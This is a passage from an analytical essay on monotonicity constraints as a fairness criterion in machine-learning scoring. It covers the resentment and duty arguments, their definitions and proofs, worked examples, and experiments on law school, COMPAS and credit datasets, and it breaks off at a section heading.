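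A safer approach is to replace a missing savings figure with a fixed value and add an unconstrained yes-or-no input for "missing". The rule then holds among all applicants who state their savings. It doesn't cover comparisons between stating savings and leaving the field blank, so some people could still get a higher score by withholding the figure.

Steps added after training can also undo the guarantee, such as a new output layer with just one negative weight, or averaging the score with an unconstrained model's. A table that converts score bands into observed repayment rates also undoes it if a higher band happens to have repaid less often. A lender that uses separate networks for applicants below and above €10,000 in savings has no guarantee that the score won't drop at that boundary, even if both networks are monotone.

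Tests on samples help catch these mistakes. A developer can take real application forms, raise only the savings, and run both versions through the whole system up to the final decision. This test could easily miss a dip in the score between €5,000 and €5,500, but a reversed scale or a misplaced code affects so many applicants that a few hundred pairs should reveal it.

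## The argument from resentment

A built-in constraint guarantees that extra savings never lower a score. Whether this makes the score fairer is a moral question, and Cole and Williamson answer it with an argument about resentment:

1. People resent a rule that would have given them a higher score in another protected group, such as another race or gender, with the same qualifications.
2. People also resent a rule that would have given them a higher score for worse qualifications.
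3. A scoring rule can prevent both kinds of resentment and still be fairly accurate and give different groups similar average scores.

They conclude that designers should build such rules. They illustrate resentment between groups with American universities that set different admission cut-offs for different groups. Unequal schooling may justify this for the population as a whole, but applicants who face the stricter cut-off often object, and some have sued. Their examples of resentment about qualifications include a candidate rejected as overqualified and a borrower refused for asking for a smaller loan.

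### Definitions and a short proof

Write x for a person's unprotected inputs, a for their protected group and f(x, a) for their score. Cole and Williamson define three terms:

- Class resentment: the person would score higher in some other group, so f(x, a) < f(x, a′) for some a′.
- Score resentment: someone with worse inputs x′, from any group, would score higher, so f(x, a) < f(x′, a′).
- Monotonic fairness: no possible person has either kind of resentment.

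"Worse" refers only to inputs with an agreed order, such as savings, and the free inputs must match.

A score that does not use the protected attribute causes no class resentment, because f(x, a) and f(x, a′) are then the same number. Conversely, if nobody in either of two groups would gain by switching to the other, people with the same inputs must get the same score in both. Every rule without class resentment therefore works as if it ignored the attribute.

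Leaving the protected attribute out is also much easier than checking a network that uses it. Wurm proves that deciding whether swapping the attribute can ever change a ReLU network's decision is co-NP-complete, as is checking monotonicity.

The sign constraint prevents score resentment. Making the ordered inputs worse one at a time turns x into x′, and no step raises the score. Since the score does not depend on the group, the person with x′ cannot score higher than the person with x.

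Both definitions compare people with the same free inputs. A score can therefore penalise graduates of historically black universities without causing any class resentment, as long as it penalises a white graduate of the same university equally.

### An order instead of a distance

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had proposed a different standard, individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar treatment. Their rule M gives each person a probability for each outcome, and for every two people x and y it must satisfy

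D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d is how different the two people are for this decision, and D is how different their probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the gap between their chances of approval.

Suppose Ben has €8,000 in savings, Anna has €5,000, and they are otherwise identical. If the distance between them is 0.1, individual fairness lets their chances of approval differ by up to ten percentage points in either direction, so the rule may give Anna 80% and Ben 72%. Monotonic fairness forbids this but would allow 10% for Anna and 90% for Ben, so neither standard implies the other. Wang and Gupta draw a similar contrast between individual fairness, which aims for equal outcomes, and monotonicity, which ensures that any unequal treatment goes in the right direction.

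The distance is hard to specify because a bank would have to decide how many months in a job count for as much as €1,000 in savings. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to such a distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and they imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation supplying it. Monotonic fairness is easier to use in practice because it needs only the judgement that more savings are no worse than less. But this ordering does not limit how far the score may jump, and it does not apply to free inputs.

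Cole and Williamson suggest filling this gap with a limit on how steeply the score can change. They did not impose one in their experiments, noting that networks like theirs always have some finite limit. This is a weak assurance, since that limit can be so high that a few euros of savings move an applicant's score from 10% to 90%.

They also treat individual fairness as a protection against class resentment, but it offers that protection only if the distance used to compare people ignores group membership. Dwork and colleagues allow distances that take group membership into account. They mention colleges that add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students. Under such a distance, two students with different scores can count as equals.

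### How a parity penalty comes to punish merit

Score resentment can arise from an attempt to treat groups equally, as Cole and Williamson show with simulated applicants. Each applicant has one input, merit, which predicts their later performance almost exactly. Merit averages 0 in both groups but varies more in the majority, which makes up 60% of applicants. A network has to choose whom to accept for a limited number of places:

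- Trained only to pick the best performers, it accepts people above a merit of about 1. The majority's odds of acceptance are then 2.58 times the minority's.
- With a penalty for unequal acceptance rates, the odds ratio drops to 1.13. But everyone with a merit between 0.9 and 4.0 now gets a lower score than someone at 0.9.
- With the penalty and a monotonicity constraint, the odds ratio is 1.11 and the score never falls as merit rises.

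The dip appears because the network sees merit but not group membership, so it has to treat merit as a clue to the group. An idealised version of the problem makes this visible. If λ is the weight on equal acceptance rates, giving a place to someone with merit x is worth

x − λ · (majority share at x / 0.6 − minority share at x / 0.4).

The shares are the two groups' proportions among applicants with that merit. Dividing by group size reflects the fact that one more place changes a small group's acceptance rate by more. With standard deviations of 1 for the minority and 3 for the majority, and λ = 1.1, the values are:

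| Merit | Majority share at this merit | Value of a place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.22 |
| 1 | 44% | 1.74 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.32 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 2.17 |

Applicants with a merit of 2 or 3 lose out to those with a merit of 1 because they probably belong to the majority and their merit is too low to make up for it. A merit of 4 is high enough to do so.

A monotone rule can't skip the people in the middle. The network of Cole and Williamson instead made acceptance less certain at the top and gave people with lower merit some chance. In effect, it ran a lottery. The next table compares four rules that each fill places for about 29% of all applicants, using the same idealised numbers:

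| Rule | Minority and majority accepted | Average merit of those accepted | Resentment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above 1 | 16% and 37% | 2.7 | none |
| Everyone from 0.4 to 1.6 and above 3.3 | 29% and 29% | 2.0 | score |
| A 57% chance for everyone above 0 | 29% and 29% | 1.8 | none |
| Minority above 0.57, majority above 1.70 | 29% and 29% | 2.6 | class |

(The first rule has an odds ratio of 3.1, not 2.58, so the trained network's cut-off was probably slightly below 1.)

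Some monotone rules are better than the lottery, but any with equal acceptance rates achieves that balance only by leaving acceptance partly to chance. If a university ranked applicants by a score that always rises with merit and then took the top 29%, it would accept the same people as the plain cut-off, and the imbalance would return. The same problem can arise in credit, because lenders commonly approve everyone above a cut-off. A monotone score with several inputs can balance the groups more easily, but equal average scores still do not guarantee equal approval rates.

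A lottery also causes ordinary resentment. For any two applicants above 0, there is about a one in four chance that the stronger is rejected and the weaker accepted. The definition excludes this because it compares their chances before the draw.

Separate cut-offs lose hardly any merit, but they cause class resentment, since an applicant with a merit of 1 gets in only if they belong to the minority. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove more generally that, for given acceptance rates in each group, no rule that ignores the group is more accurate than separate cut-offs on the estimated probability of success. On a dataset about who earns over $50,000, a group-blind method gave women the favourable prediction 29% as often as men, while separate cut-offs gave it 53% as often at the same accuracy. Avoiding all class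 resentment therefore means giving up some accuracy or some balance between groups.

Monotonicity also does not stop a group-blind rule from using irrelevant inputs to guess the group. Lipton and colleagues simulated a company that had hired people based only on work experience, which favoured men because they had more of it. A method that equalised men's and women's hiring rates without using gender as an input learned to favour long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the company would previously have hired. The learned rule is linear in experience and hair length, so more experience still helps anyone whose hair length stays the same. If hair length is a free input, such a rule causes neither class resentment nor score resentment.

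### The experiments

Cole and Williamson tested their method on three datasets that were already standard in 2019:

| Data | People | Predicted outcome | Protected attribute | Ordered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, 1991 | about 17,400 | First-year grades at or above the median | Gender | Both: undergraduate grades and LSAT score |
| COMPAS, 2013–14 | 6,150 | Reoffending within two years | Race | Four of five: counts of earlier offences |
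| German credit | 1,000 | Repayment | Age | Seven of 58 |

Each network had four hidden layers of ten tanh units and minimised the loss

α · (gap between the groups' average scores) + (1 − α) · (cross-entropy).

The weight α ranges from 0, where only the fit to past outcomes counts, to 1, where only the gap counts. They trained 100 monotonic networks and 100 unconstrained ones with random values of α, mostly near 0 or 1. They also trained 100 models with Fair Representations, an earlier method that describes each person as a mixture of ten typical cases and penalises differences between groups in these mixtures.

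For a given gap between groups, the monotonic networks were usually as accurate as the other two methods or slightly less so. Cole and Williamson call the loss small and likely tolerable, but they show it only in scatter plots, without averages or margins of error. They also measure accuracy as the average probability a model assigned to the actual outcome, rather than the usual share of correct predictions.

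The other methods caused more score resentment as the gap between groups shrank. In the law school data, this happened because women tended to have higher undergraduate grades than men but lower LSAT scores. When the weight on parity was high, the unconstrained network started to favour low LSAT scores among applicants with good grades. Some applicants could have raised their chances by reporting a lower LSAT score, the same kind of dip that appeared in the simulation. Apart from preventing resentment, the constraint is useful because a school that rewards lower scores gives applicants a reason to do badly on the test.

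These results are from 2019 and use small, old datasets. The LSAT has changed a lot since 1991, the law school data include only students who were admitted, and the German test set has 200 people.

No later study seems to have repeated the full comparison, but Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, tested whether monotonicity reduces accuracy on two of the same data sources. They compared monotonic additive models, trained with a penalty for reversals, with unconstrained additive models and ordinary networks. On 1,803 defendants from the COMPAS data, the monotonic model made 602 errors, the unconstrained additive model 613 and the ordinary network 607. In predicting which of 4,673 law students would pass the bar exam at the first attempt, the models made 413, 417 and 418 errors respectively. The differences are too small to show that monotonicity improves accuracy,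 but they support the view that it does little to reduce it here. Chen and Zhang left race and sex out of the inputs and did not measure gaps between groups or count resentment.

### What zero resentment measures

The monotonic networks had zero resentment in every run because the constraint rules it out. The resentment plots therefore measure how often the rival methods break the rule, not whether the monotonic networks are fair in other ways. Class resentment was also zero throughout, because none of the three methods takes the protected attribute as an input. The argument about class resentment is directed against separate cut-offs for each group, which the experiments do not include.

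A constant score also causes no resentment. A lender that gives everyone 50% never ranks a worse applicant above a better one, and it meets the standard of Dwork and colleagues for any distance, as they point out. At α = 1, a constant score also achieves the lowest possible loss. Zero resentment is therefore valuable only in a score that also separates good risks from bad ones.

The estimates for the rival methods are too low because Cole and Williamson searched only the test set for people with worse inputs and higher scores, while the definition covers any possible person. Nearly everyone has a comparable peer among the thousands of law students, who have two inputs each. In the German data, a peer must match on 51 attributes and there are only 199 other people, so a method could break the rule for most applicants and still show almost no resentment. Cole and Williamson acknowledge this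 undercount, which makes their own method look less advantageous than it is. They could have measured what the definition describes by changing one ordered input of each applicant and checking for a reversal, as Sivaraman and colleagues did with a solver.

The estimate also gives every reversal the same weight, whether an applicant scores 0.001 or 0.5 below a weaker peer. *FA\*IR* (2017), a method for ranking candidates under a group constraint, offers a more informative measure by comparing each person with the least qualified candidate ranked above them.

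### Whether resentment is evidence of unfairness

In these definitions, "resentment" is a relation between scores rather than a feeling. Economists use "envy" in a similar way when they call a distribution envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Envy* points out that a distribution can fail this test without anyone feeling envy. Likewise, an applicant with €8,000 who scores below one with €5,000 will probably never find out.

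If the aim is to avoid real anger, complaints and lawsuits, the argument needs evidence about what applicants feel. The lawsuits over university admissions are some evidence of class resentment. Cole and Williamson give only hypothetical cases of score resentment. Sivaraman and colleagues also expect monotonicity to relieve some of the frustration at arbitrary outcomes, but they did not ask anyone either.

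An argument from resentment to fairness depends on what resentment can prove. Philosophers usually distinguish resentment from envy by its content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* explains, resentment involves a moral complaint against someone, which envy need not. But the complaint can be mistaken. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, holds that people must explain a moral feeling by a moral principle, but that the explanation can be partly false as long as they accept it.

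In *Unreasonable Resentments*, MacLachlan describes the standard philosophical view that resentment expresses a moral claim, which stands until evidence discredits it. On this view, resentment is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a wrong, because people can misread the situation, blame the wrong person or exaggerate the offence. In MacLachlan's examples, some people resent taxi drivers with foreign accents or efforts to make spaces accessible. A designer who tried to minimise all resentment would have to accommodate these people too.

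Counting only justified resentment avoids this, but then someone has to decide which complaints are justified. *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) offers one criterion: within each group, people with higher scores should be at least as likely to be qualified as people with lower scores. This can conflict with monotonic fairness. Suppose large balances in one group mostly come from private loans, so its members with more savings repay less often. A score that rewards savings then causes no score resentment, but it ranks members of that group who are less likely to repay above those who are more likely to. Using US census data, Okati and colleagues found that the chance of such a reversal for members of minority groups can be significant. Merging neighbouring score levels often removed the problem with little loss.

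MacLachlan also warns that sorting resentment into reasonable and unreasonable tends to dismiss the anger of the most vulnerable, whose interests the prevailing moral framework represents least. Some of their grievances do not come down to a single injury. Cole and Williamson's definitions have this weakness. A student with a low test score from a poorly funded school may be unable to point to anyone who did worse and was accepted, or to anyone in another group who had the same score but a different result. Under these definitions, that student has no resentment. Cole and Williamson mention unequal school funding, but only the parity penalty in their method responds to it.

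The philosopher P. F. Strawson gave a different account of resentment, in which we resent a lack of goodwill towards us. *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* builds on this idea to argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from different groups, not on the outcomes for those groups. On this view, a dip in the score caused by a few unlucky borrowers would not be unfair in itself, but a lender that knew about it and did nothing would show little concern for the people affected.

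The argument from resentment is convincing for savings, but it depends on the principle that a lender should not count savings against the person who has them. Resentment is at most a sign that someone has broken that principle, since the applicant with €8,000 has a good complaint even if they never learn that having more savings lowered their score.

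## The argument from duty, and what it implies for groups

A lender need not ask whether applicants would resent losing points for their savings before deciding that savings must never count against them. Wang and Gupta argue directly from such rules. They hold that some inputs may count in a person's favour but never against them, and that a model should obey such a rule whatever its effect on the overall results.

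### A duty instead of a target

Wang and Gupta call their approach deontological, from the Greek word for duty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains, the most familiar deontological theories hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. Consequentialist theories judge choices only by their effects. The usual example is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy person for the organs. If only the number of lives counts, the surgeon should do it, but a deontologist would forbid it.

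Most measures of fairness in machine learning are consequentialist in this sense, because they compare the average results of different groups. A monotonicity rule limits how the model's output may change with one input, and applies to every applicant separately.

The encyclopedia entry also describes a deontological norm as something to obey, not maximise. A sign constraint treats the savings rule this way, whereas a penalty lets a large enough gain in accuracy outweigh a breach. In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Tan (2026) holds that a credit-scoring model that breaks the rule is inadmissible, however accurate it is. Tan presents this as a moral commitment that goes beyond what regulators require.

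A lender can also announce a duty in advance. Narayan and Zhao point out in *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* that developers can tell users before training that the model will never penalise higher grades. A lender can promise equal average scores only after seeing the data, and that promise may fail when different people apply.

The duty is less absolute than the ban on killing, since a lender can still refuse someone with large savings who asks for too large a loan. Wang and Gupta refer to the philosopher W. D. Ross's "prima facie duties", which bind us unless a weightier duty overrides them. Similarly, savings can only count in the applicant's favor, but other inputs can outweigh them.

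A consequentialist could adopt the same rule for different reasons. A law school might never penalise high test scores so that applicants have no reason to do badly. The word "deontological" therefore describes the form of the rule. A lender treats the rule as a duty only if it would keep it even when the results got worse.

This also affects what an applicant can demand. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, list the expectation that a higher income should help, all else equal, among people's common rules of thumb. They argue that a breach of this rule shows only that the model's estimate is wrong somewhere near the applicant's case, which is not enough to overturn a refusal. But they judge decisions by the lender's own principles, such as lending only to people who will repay. If the lender has also accepted the monotonicity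 rule as a duty, a breach violates those principles even if the applicant would have defaulted.

### Merit and need

Wang and Gupta defend two principles: "do not penalize good attributes," which covers savings, grades and work experience, and "favor the less fortunate," which covers inputs that show who is worse off. For example, the American transplant system gives sicker patients a higher score. Mathematically, both principles are the same inequality, where z is savings in one case and poverty or illness in the other.

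The two principles have different effects on the model's predictions. People with more savings are usually more likely to repay, so a score that falls as savings rise is probably a mistake, and the constraint corrects it. A school's poverty may have no bearing on whether its project succeeds, or may even make success less likely. Requiring that greater poverty never lower the score then turns a prediction into a ranking of priorities, which needs a moral defence because it can't be justified on grounds of accuracy.

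To favour the less fortunate, the model also needs data that identifies them. A funder must therefore use poverty as an input, even though this would create what Cole and Williamson call class resentment when an equally good but richer school loses out.

"Favor" is too strong a word for what the constraint guarantees, since a model that ignores poverty altogether still satisfies it. To guarantee the poor an advantage, a developer would have to require the score to rise with poverty by some minimum amount.

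The constraint works equally well for rules that nobody would call duties. Wang and Gupta's examples include larger fines for longer illegal parking and more pay for a babysitter who works more hours, but also higher percentage tips at more upscale restaurants, which is an American custom. A developer can impose any direction on any input, so the moral case for each rule has to come from outside the model.

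### Three experiments with additive models

All of Wang and Gupta's constrained models were generalized additive models, which add up one curve per input, and not deep networks. Each curve consisted of straight pieces between 20 points, and keeping the values at those points in order made it monotone. They trained on 70% of each dataset, used 10% to choose the learning rate and tested on the remaining 20%:

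| Data | Inputs | Constrained inputs | Test result without constraints | Test result with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 2 | 2 | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Credit cards | 2 | 1 | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Credit cards | 24 | 6 | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| School funding | 2 | 2 | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| School funding | 28 | 2 | 0.746 | 0.746 |

The percentages are accuracies. The school funding figures are AUCs, which give the chance that a randomly chosen successful project scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

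The models used undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and LSAT score to predict whether each of 27,234 law students would pass the bar exam. Wang and Gupta also trained an unconstrained two-layer network. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, it rated those with a GPA of 2.7 above those with a GPA of 3.5. Among students with a GPA of 2.5, it rated those with an LSAT score of 10 above those with a score of 15. The network's test accuracy was 94.89%, the same as the unconstrained additive model's.

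These accuracies are weak evidence of how much the constraint hurts prediction. Since 94.86% of the students passed, predicting a pass for everyone would be almost as accurate as any of the models. The constrained model classified about four more of the roughly 5,400 test students correctly than the unconstrained one did.

*Shape constraints for ethics*, a tutorial for Google's TensorFlow software library, repeats the experiment with lattice models, which let grades and test scores interact. Accuracy was 94.80% without constraints and 94.87% with them. Cross-entropy, which also reflects how confident each prediction was, improved slightly from 0.1672 to 0.1654. But the constrained model also fitted the training data slightly better, which must be due to imperfect training, because the unconstrained model could have learned the same function. Any loss in performance from the constraint is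 therefore too small to distinguish from the noise of training.

The constraint stopped the two-input model from rating Taiwanese credit card holders five to six months overdue as safer than those two to three months overdue, and it did not lower accuracy. But when the model used all 24 inputs, with a constraint on each of the six months of repayment history, it made about 70 more errors in 6,000 test cases than without the constraint.

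Wang and Gupta put this down to chance, because accuracy on the training data fell by only 0.09 points. That explanation is weaker than it sounds, because the two models would have to give different predictions for about 1,200 of the 6,000 people for a difference of 70 errors to lie within two standard errors of zero. This is their only experiment in which obeying the rule may have noticeably reduced accuracy, and repeating it on other random splits would show whether it did.

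The tutorial's version of the two-input model constrains marital status as well as repayment, so the predicted risk can never fall from one marital status code to the next. The text gives a reason only for the repayment rule. This looks like an oversight, but anyone who reused the code to make a model more ethical would impose a ranking of marital statuses that nobody had defended.

On the website DonorsChoose.org, American teachers ask the public to pay for classroom projects. The dataset contains 619,327 proposals. The site classed 5.9% of them as "exciting", based partly on whether they were fully funded. Wang and Gupta required that the score never fall as a school's poverty level rises or as a project reaches more students. The unconstrained two-input model broke both rules. It scored schools at poverty level 2 below the richer schools at level 1 at every project size, and it scored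 projects for 30 to 100 students above larger ones.

The constraints left the AUC almost unchanged. But the two-input models were barely better than guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose.

### Why the poorer group can still score lower on average

Statistical parity requires a model's predictions not to depend on group membership, so that each group has the same average score or approval rate. Wang and Gupta use a one-sided version that only forbids the richer group from having the higher average. A model can violate this version even if it never scores a poorer pupil below an equally qualified richer one.

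Suppose a college scores pupils by their grades and gives poorer pupils a bonus of 0.1:

| | Score with low grades | Score with high grades | Share with high grades | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer pupils | 0.2 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.68 |
| Poorer pupils | 0.3 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.42 |

The averages are

0.2 · 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.68 and 0.8 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.42.

Poorer pupils score higher than other pupils at each level of grades, but their average score is 0.26 lower because far fewer of them have high grades. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

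If the scores are chances of admission, the college admits poorer pupils 62% as often as richer ones. The "four-fifths rule" in US employment law sets a minimum of 80%. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) uses this rule as an example of a limit on such gaps. Equal admission rates would require a much larger bonus. Even if the college admitted every poorer pupil with high grades, it would also have to admit 60% of those with low grades, compared with 20% of richer pupils with low grades.

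Equal averages do not guarantee monotonicity either. Wang and Gupta imagine a sports team in a population where men and women have the same distribution of heights. The team accepts every man above the median height and every woman below it. Because it accepts half of each sex, checking only the acceptance rates would miss that, at any given height, the team takes everyone of one sex and nobody of the other.

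### What the constraint guarantees about averages

Wang and Gupta prove that constraining the group attribute itself, here poverty, puts some limit on the gap. For each set of qualifications, divide the share of richer pupils who have them by the share of poorer pupils who do, and call the largest of these ratios C. If no score is negative, then

average of the richer group ≤ C · average of the poorer group.

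In the example, the ratio is 80/20 = 4 for high grades and 20/80 = 0.25 for low grades, so C is 4. The proof has two steps:

1. Give the richer pupils the scores that poorer pupils with the same grades receive. By monotonicity, this cannot lower the richer group's average, and here it raises it from 0.68 to 0.78.
2. At each level of grades, the share of richer pupils is at most four times the share of poorer pupils. The 0.78 therefore cannot exceed 4 · 0.42 = 1.68.

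A limit of 1.68 is useless for scores that cannot exceed 1. Applied in reverse, the same inequality guarantees only that the poorer group averages at least 0.17 when the richer group averages 0.68. No better limit follows from C alone, because a college that gives every pupil with high grades a score of 1 and everyone else 0 obeys the rule, and its group averages are 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of exactly four to one.

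The limit is useful when the groups have similar qualifications. If their qualifications are identical, C is 1 and the constraint guarantees one-sided parity. But C tends to grow as the model uses more inputs. With three independent inputs that each differ between the groups as much as grades do here, C is 4³ = 64. If some combination of qualifications occurs only among richer pupils, there is no limit.

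For yes-or-no decisions, Wang and Gupta derive a tighter limit from the qualifications of the people accepted. In the example, 94.1% of the richer pupils whom the college admits have high grades, compared with 42.9% of the poorer ones. The ratio of admission rates can be at most 4 · 42.9/94.1 = 1.82, and the actual ratio is 1.62. But anyone who knows whom the college admitted can calculate the admission rates directly. Wang and Gupta prove a similar result for equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who would succeed.

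Another of their results concerns making an existing score monotone. The method replaces a table of scores, one for each combination of poverty level and qualifications, with the closest table in which scores never fall as poverty rises. (Closest means the smallest sum of squared changes.) This never raises a score in the richest group or lowers one in the poorest, so the richest group's average lead over the poorest cannot grow. The average gap between neighbouring groups cannot grow either, since those gaps add up to that lead.

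With more than two groups, the gap between two of them can still grow. Suppose the applicants to one programme score 3, 1 and 0.5, from the richest of three groups to the poorest, and all other pupils score 0. The closest scores that never fall in that order are 1.5 for all three. If 90% of the middle group and 10% of the poorest group apply to this programme, the middle group's average lead over the poorest rises from 0.85 to 1.2.

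The result also does not describe how constrained models are ordinarily trained. Training searches for the monotone function that best fits the data, which may not be the one closest to what an unconstrained model would have learned.

These theorems also don't cover a rule on savings, because they apply only to constraints on the input that defines the groups. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.6 to people with small savings and 0.5 to people with large savings, and 80% of the richer group but only 20% of the poorer group have large savings. The closest monotone score is 0.55 for everyone. This raises the richer group's average from 0.52 to 0.55 and lowers the poorer group's from 0.58 to 0.55. Protecting people with savings can therefore reduce the poorer group's advantage.

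### The gaps in the school funding data

Wang and Gupta measured the largest amount by which a richer poverty level led a poorer one, both in acceptance rates overall and in acceptance rates among exciting projects:

| Model | Largest parity gap | Largest equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, unconstrained | 0.00704 | 0.00707 |
| 2 inputs, constrained | 0.00017 | 0.00037 |
| 28 inputs, unconstrained | 0.00751 | 0.00397 |
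| 28 inputs, constrained | 0.00261 | 0.00331 |

With two inputs, the constraints almost eliminated both gaps. With 28, the parity gap fell by about two thirds and the equal opportunity gap by a sixth. Wang and Gupta believe the improvement was smaller because the extra inputs weaken the theoretical limits, as in the example with three inputs.

The gaps were below one percentage point even without constraints, but the paper does not report how many projects the models accepted, so it is unclear whether that is small. A lead of 0.7 points hardly matters if half of all projects qualify, but it matters a lot if only 2% do. The change in equal opportunity with 28 inputs is tiny. If the figures come from the test set, which should contain about 7,300 exciting projects, changing fewer than five decisions could account for it. Since the models had constraints on both poverty and the number of students,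 the experiment does not isolate the effect of favouring poorer schools.

### Monotonicity as one part of fairness

Wang and Gupta call monotonicity constraints necessary but not sufficient for responsible AI. A developer has to find and constrain every relevant input, and harmless-looking inputs can still reveal sensitive information and lead to indirect discrimination. The method also does not apply directly to inputs without an order, such as addresses, photos and voice recordings.

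The duty not to penalise good attributes clearly applies to job applications written as free text, but these raise the same difficulty. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models released in 2024 and 2025 on pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs, and larger, newer models generally did better than smaller, older ones. Some of the failures were refusals to choose, so the model did not necessarily prefer the weaker candidate in all of the remaining 4%. A language model has no single input for "qualifications" whose weights a developer could make positive, so the employer can test for breaches but cannot rule them out with a sign constraint.

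Chen and Zhang argue more broadly that monotonicity is a facet of fairness in its own right, alongside statistical parity, and that developers should enforce it in criminal justice, education, health care and finance. Part of their case is that a monotone relationship often doesn't show up in data. They simulated an outcome that always rises with a count, such as the number of past offences, but by less each time. Each simulation had 10,000 cases. In their middle setting, the average outcome falsely appeared to fall at some step between counts of 0 and 4 in about 8% to 10% of simulations. Doubling the noise raised this to 25%, and making high counts rarer raised it to 30%.

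Their results on real data fit this explanation. An unconstrained additive model counted better first-year law school grades slightly against students in part of the range, and the constraint corrected this. On data from 2,465 home equity credit applicants, the constrained model made 665 errors and the unconstrained one 673. These results support enforcing the rule when there is already reason to believe it, since the data alone can mislead and the rule can correct this with little loss of accuracy.

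The claim that monotonicity is part of fairness is a moral premise, and Chen and Zhang do not show that it is true. They open with Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means, but several of their arguments concern consequences. For instance, they worry that a model that undervalues first-year grades would discourage students from working in their first year. They also warn of catastrophic outcomes, although they measured only the models' predictions, not the effects on people.

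Their medical example shows that a model can follow sensible-looking rules and still be useless. They predicted deaths within a year of lung cancer surgery and required that coughing blood raise the predicted risk at least as much as an ordinary cough. This rule compares two inputs, unlike the rule for savings. Among 117 test patients, the constrained model predicted eight deaths, all wrongly, and missed all 16 patients who died. The unconstrained additive model did equally badly.

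A newer medical study gives better evidence on accuracy. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) describes a tree-based model of bladder cancer recurrence that treated some signs of worse disease as protective. Seven monotonicity constraints removed every detected reversal without making the model worse at ranking patients by risk. They did this mainly by nearly eliminating the influence of the inputs the model had got backwards. Out of 18 inputs, tumour stage fell to 17th in importance, tumour grade to 15th, and carcinoma in situ, an early but aggressive form of the disease, to last. The model no longer lowered a patient's risk score for a worse tumour, but it hardly raised the score either.

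## Credit scoring: cost in accuracy, wrong directions, reasons for refusal

A lender that treats the savings rule as a duty would accept some loss of accuracy to keep it, but would still want to know how much. Koklev measured the loss on five public credit datasets, using gradient boosting models rather than neural networks. According to Tan, credit pipelines increasingly use gradient boosting. Gradient boosting adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

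A decision tree sorts applicants by yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have more than €5,000 in savings, and gives everyone in the same final group the same value. To make a tree monotone, the software rejects any question about savings that would give the group with more savings the worse value. It also limits the values of later groups so that they can't undo this order. The sum of such trees is monotone too.

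### The price of monotonicity

Koklev trained models with and without constraints on the same data, using three software libraries: XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Each model got its own best settings from the same grid of 625 combinations (256 for the largest dataset). The main measure was again the AUC, here the chance that a defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a borrower who repaid. The "price of monotonicity" is the relative loss:

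price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints × 100%.

A negative price means that the constraints helped.

| Dataset | Cases | Constrained inputs | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, personal loans | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit, borrowers in distress | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
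| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 0.2% | −0.5% |

On the two largest datasets the loss was 0.2% or less. Koklev concludes that constraints cause the largest losses when there are many of them relative to the number of cases. Only the Polish data support this directly. The German dataset is much smaller but has few constraints, and it shows no clear loss.

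The AUC understates the loss of accuracy on the Polish data. Only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt, so a model can rank most pairs correctly and still be poor at picking out the failures. The area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on how many of the flagged companies really fail, fell by 14% to 16%. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, got 13% worse, which would matter to a bank that sets interest rates from these probabilities.

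Expressing the loss as a percentage of the AUC also generally understates the effect of the constraints, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. If a model has an AUC of 0.79, a 1.2% reduction removes about 3% of its lead over guessing.

The German figures are too uncertain to show either a loss or a gain in accuracy. With 300 test cases, the 95% interval is −1.0% to 3.2% for XGBoost, −1.3% to 1.8% for LightGBM and −1.9% to 0.8% for CatBoost. The figures also don't test a constraint on savings. Koklev constrained only numerical inputs (loan length, loan amount, instalment rate and years at the current address) and left savings unconstrained because the file records them as categories.

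All the intervals come from resampling the test cases, so they do not cover the variation from training on a different split of the data. Koklev names this as a limitation.

### How far this carries over to networks

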